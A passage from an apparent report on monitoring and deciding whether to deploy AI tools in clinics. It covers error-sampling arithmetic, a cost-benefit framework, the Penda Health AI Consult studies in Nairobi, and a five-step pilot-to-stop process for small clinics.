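A monthly sample of 20 notes has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of including at least one error if 10% of notes are wrong, but only a 33% chance if 2% are. At the 2% rate, the chance rises to 99% over a year of checks, but by then the clinic will have written about 440 faulty notes.

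The clinic has to decide in advance which errors count and how many are a reason to act, since finding one isn't enough by itself. At UC Davis, about a third of the drafts contained an error that the doctors rated as more than negligible, and 5.3% contained one that could have caused serious harm if nobody had corrected it. If 5% of the clinic's drafts contain a serious error, it will find one in a typical month. It would find four or more by chance in about one month every five years, but in more than half of all months if the rate had risen to 20%. Pausing after four serious errors in a month is therefore a workable rule for catching a bad failure, but if the rate had risen only to 10%, the clinic would reach four in just one month in eight or so.

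The same sample can show whether doctors catch the scribe's mistakes, if the clinic keeps the drafts. Schabacker, of ECRI, warned that a clinician's brief glance at an X-ray doesn't show how often reviewers catch serious errors, Health Data Management reported. At the UC Davis rate, three months of checks would find about 19 drafts with an error, and the signed notes would show how many of those the doctors had corrected. Their review is probably working if they corrected 18, but if they corrected only eight, improving the scribe won't fully solve the clinic's problem.

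A sample of this size can miss a lot. The clinic could find no serious errors in the 240 notes it checks in a year even if one note in 80 has one, which would be 275 notes a year. If one patient in 20 has limited English, about 12 of the 240 notes will be for those patients. And if an update breaks something just after the monthly check, the clinic will write about 1,800 notes before the next one.

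A reviewer who reads only the finished note will also miss most of its errors. Sorin and Klang (2026), in *AI Scribe Safety*, point out that a note doesn't show what it leaves out, and omissions made up 84% of the errors that Draper and colleagues found. The reviewer needs the recording, a transcript or a fresh memory of the visit. Sorin and Klang also warn that errors spread after the doctor signs the note. A wrong dose can pass into the next medication list, a referral letter and another AI tool's summary, but it counts as only one error in the sample.

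A few targeted checks can fill some of these gaps. Fox and colleagues found that failures were concentrated in allergies, medication and invented details of the patient's identity. Two of the three scribes also recorded physical examinations that could not have happened, because the consultations were by telephone. A manager with no medical training could search a month's telephone notes for examination findings in a few minutes. The clinic should count the results of these checks separately, because notes chosen for being risky can't show the overall error rate.

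### When to deploy and when to decline

Whether to use a tool at all depends on what the organisation would really do without it. Let B be the expected benefit compared with that alternative, U the cost of upkeep, H₁ the extra harm to expect with upkeep, and H₀ the extra harm without it. The choice is then between three values:

| Option | Value |
|---|---|
| Use the tool and maintain it | B − H₁ − U |
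| Use the tool without maintaining it | B − H₀ |
| Stay with the alternative | 0 |

The organisation should pick the option with the highest net benefit. Upkeep is worth paying for if it costs less than the harm it prevents (U < H₀ − H₁), and an unmaintained tool is better than none only if its benefit exceeds the harm it causes (B > H₀). The estimates will be crude, so it makes sense to use a pessimistic figure for harm for anything dangerous.

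A charity might use a chatbot to draft thank-you letters, which a member of staff reads before they go out. If this saves three hours a month at £15 an hour, the benefit is £540 a year. Suppose mistakes cost £100 a year in apologies and rewriting, and two hours of checks a year, worth £30 in staff time, would halve that. The tool is then worth £460 a year with the checks and £440 without them. The charity should use it either way, and needn't worry much about formal monitoring.

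Now take a clinic that is considering a chatbot to tell patients at night whether they need urgent care. Suppose 2,000 people would use it each year, of whom 40 have something urgent, and it would send 34 of them to hospital. If the patients already have a nurse's phone line that sends 38, the clinic should decline, because four more people a year would miss urgent care. If they have no phone line and only 24 would seek help on their own, the chatbot gets 10 more people to hospital. (It may also send some people there needlessly, which counts as harm too.)

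That advantage lasts only while the chatbot stays as good as it was. If an unnoticed update cut the 34 to 20, patients would be worse off than with no chatbot. Randomly checking 240 conversations a year would hardly help, because only about five would be urgent cases. The clinic would need to test the chatbot on the same set of invented emergencies after every update. If it can't do that, it should use the chatbot only to answer questions about opening hours.

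### Going without AI when nobody can check it

Some people would prefer a simpler rule, that an organisation with no monitoring budget should not deploy AI. An organisation that doesn't check its AI has little basis for estimating H₀, and a busy manager will be tempted to guess low. A flat rule is harder to get around, and it gives funders and vendors a reason to include upkeep in the grant or the price. A five-clinician clinic that can't spare 66 hours a year would probably also struggle to respond to a serious error.

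The objection is that refusing a useful tool also harms people, especially those who already have little care. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports that sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. It adds that in low- and middle-income countries, 60% of deaths from treatable conditions are among people who had already reached the health system. Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here*, an opinion piece, suggests that AI could help close the gap in quality of care, but asks whether AI's supporters are honest about how far there is to go.

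Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, heard a whoosh in an infant's chest and referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri said she would have missed it "on any other day" and credits an AI tool that double-checks her work.

### The Penda Health studies

The tool, AI Consult, belongs to Penda Health, a network of low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who train for three years and then spend a year as supervised interns, provide most of the care. As they fill in the patient's record, OpenAI's GPT-4o reviews it in the background. A green tick means no concerns, a yellow bell means advice is available, and a red pop-up means there is a serious concern. The clinician must acknowledge a red pop-up before going on, but still makes every decision.

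*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic. A panel of 108 doctors, who didn't know which clinicians had it, then rated 5,666 of the visits. In the main seven-week period, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or about one fewer in every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors. Only about 39% of patients answered a follow-up call about a week after the visit. Among those who answered, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult said they weren't feeling better, against 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance.

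OpenAI paid for the study, chose the doctors on the panel and supplied several co-authors. The doctors often disagreed with each other about whether a visit contained an error.

Before the rollout, Penda's quality team audited 100 outputs from an earlier version of the tool. During the rollout, Penda appointed a champion at each clinic, coached clinicians who ignored red alerts, told clinicians how they ranked against colleagues, and tracked more than 8,000 model calls a day. In the first month, before most of this support began, diagnostic errors were only 6% lower with the tool and treatment errors 4% lower, and both results were compatible with no effect.

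That contrast doesn't isolate the effect of coaching, because by then clinicians had also had more practice and Penda had fixed software that responded too slowly. But finding slow software and ignored alerts is maintenance, so the results suggest that a clinic that didn't do this work would benefit much less from the same tool.

In the first month, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after a visit to a clinician who had AI Consult. The tool had issued several red alerts that recommended oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. At the time, the alerts didn't reliably appear on the screen, and Korom and colleagues couldn't establish whether the clinician saw them.

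The later trial by Agweyu and colleagues tested whether patients did better with the tool. They randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favoured the tool, but the plausible range ran from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Failures were rare and the trial was designed to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

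The clinicians with AI Consult wrote better notes and treatment plans. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts, of which 42 were at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. The trial found no sign that the tool caused serious harm, but it was too small to rule out rare harms.

The model cost four US cents per patient, while spending on antibiotics fell by 15 cents. Agweyu and colleagues caution that the total cost of owning the tool could change this comparison. The four cents don't cover Penda's quality team, its IT staff or the work of its record-system vendor.

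Fairly good evidence shows that AI Consult reduces documented errors, but there is no evidence yet that patients recover better. Penda is also not under-resourced in the sense that matters here, though many of its patients have little money. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that clinics with lower standards might benefit more, since Penda already audits its care. That is possible, but those clinics would also have fewer people to notice if an alert stopped appearing.

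These studies support funding upkeep more than doing without it. If nobody will fund it, the most defensible tools to deploy are those that only add a warning to a decision a trained person still makes. If such a tool fails to give a warning, the patient is about as well off as they would have been without it, unless the clinician has come to rely on it. A chatbot that advises patients directly lacks this protection because no trained person stands between its advice and the patient.

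### Pilot, Scale, Modify, Share and Stop

Wang and Wang propose five decision points for hospitals with few resources. They wrote them for China, drew mostly on evidence from large hospitals, and describe them as proposals for local testing, "not validated rules". They set no thresholds, and evidence that organisations do better by following them is lacking. Adapted to the five-clinician clinic, they would look something like this:

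- Pilot: one clinician tries the scribe while the manager records the time it saves, the time spent on corrections and training, every payment, and who is responsible for each task.
- Scale: the other four start only if the scribe eases a real shortage, such as clinicians finishing notes at home, and the checks can grow with its use.
- Modify: the clinic changes a template or retrains staff when it finds a fault that it has the people to fix.
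- Share: a regional body takes over some of the monitoring, provided that everyone knows who pays, who holds the data and who acts on an alert.
- Stop: the clinic reviews whether to continue if few people use the scribe, another product does the same job, a risk remains unresolved, the vendor withdraws, or the upkeep outweighs the benefit.

The Pilot step is the easiest to do badly, because a clinic that doesn't measure how long notes take beforehand can't work out later how much time the scribe saved. The Stop step is harder to follow once staff like a tool. Giving up a chatbot that few people use, as the hospital in Southeast Asia did, is fairly easy. Withdrawing a popular scribe over an unresolved risk would be much harder, so the clinic should write down its stopping conditions before the pilot begins and set aside some money for returning to typed notes.
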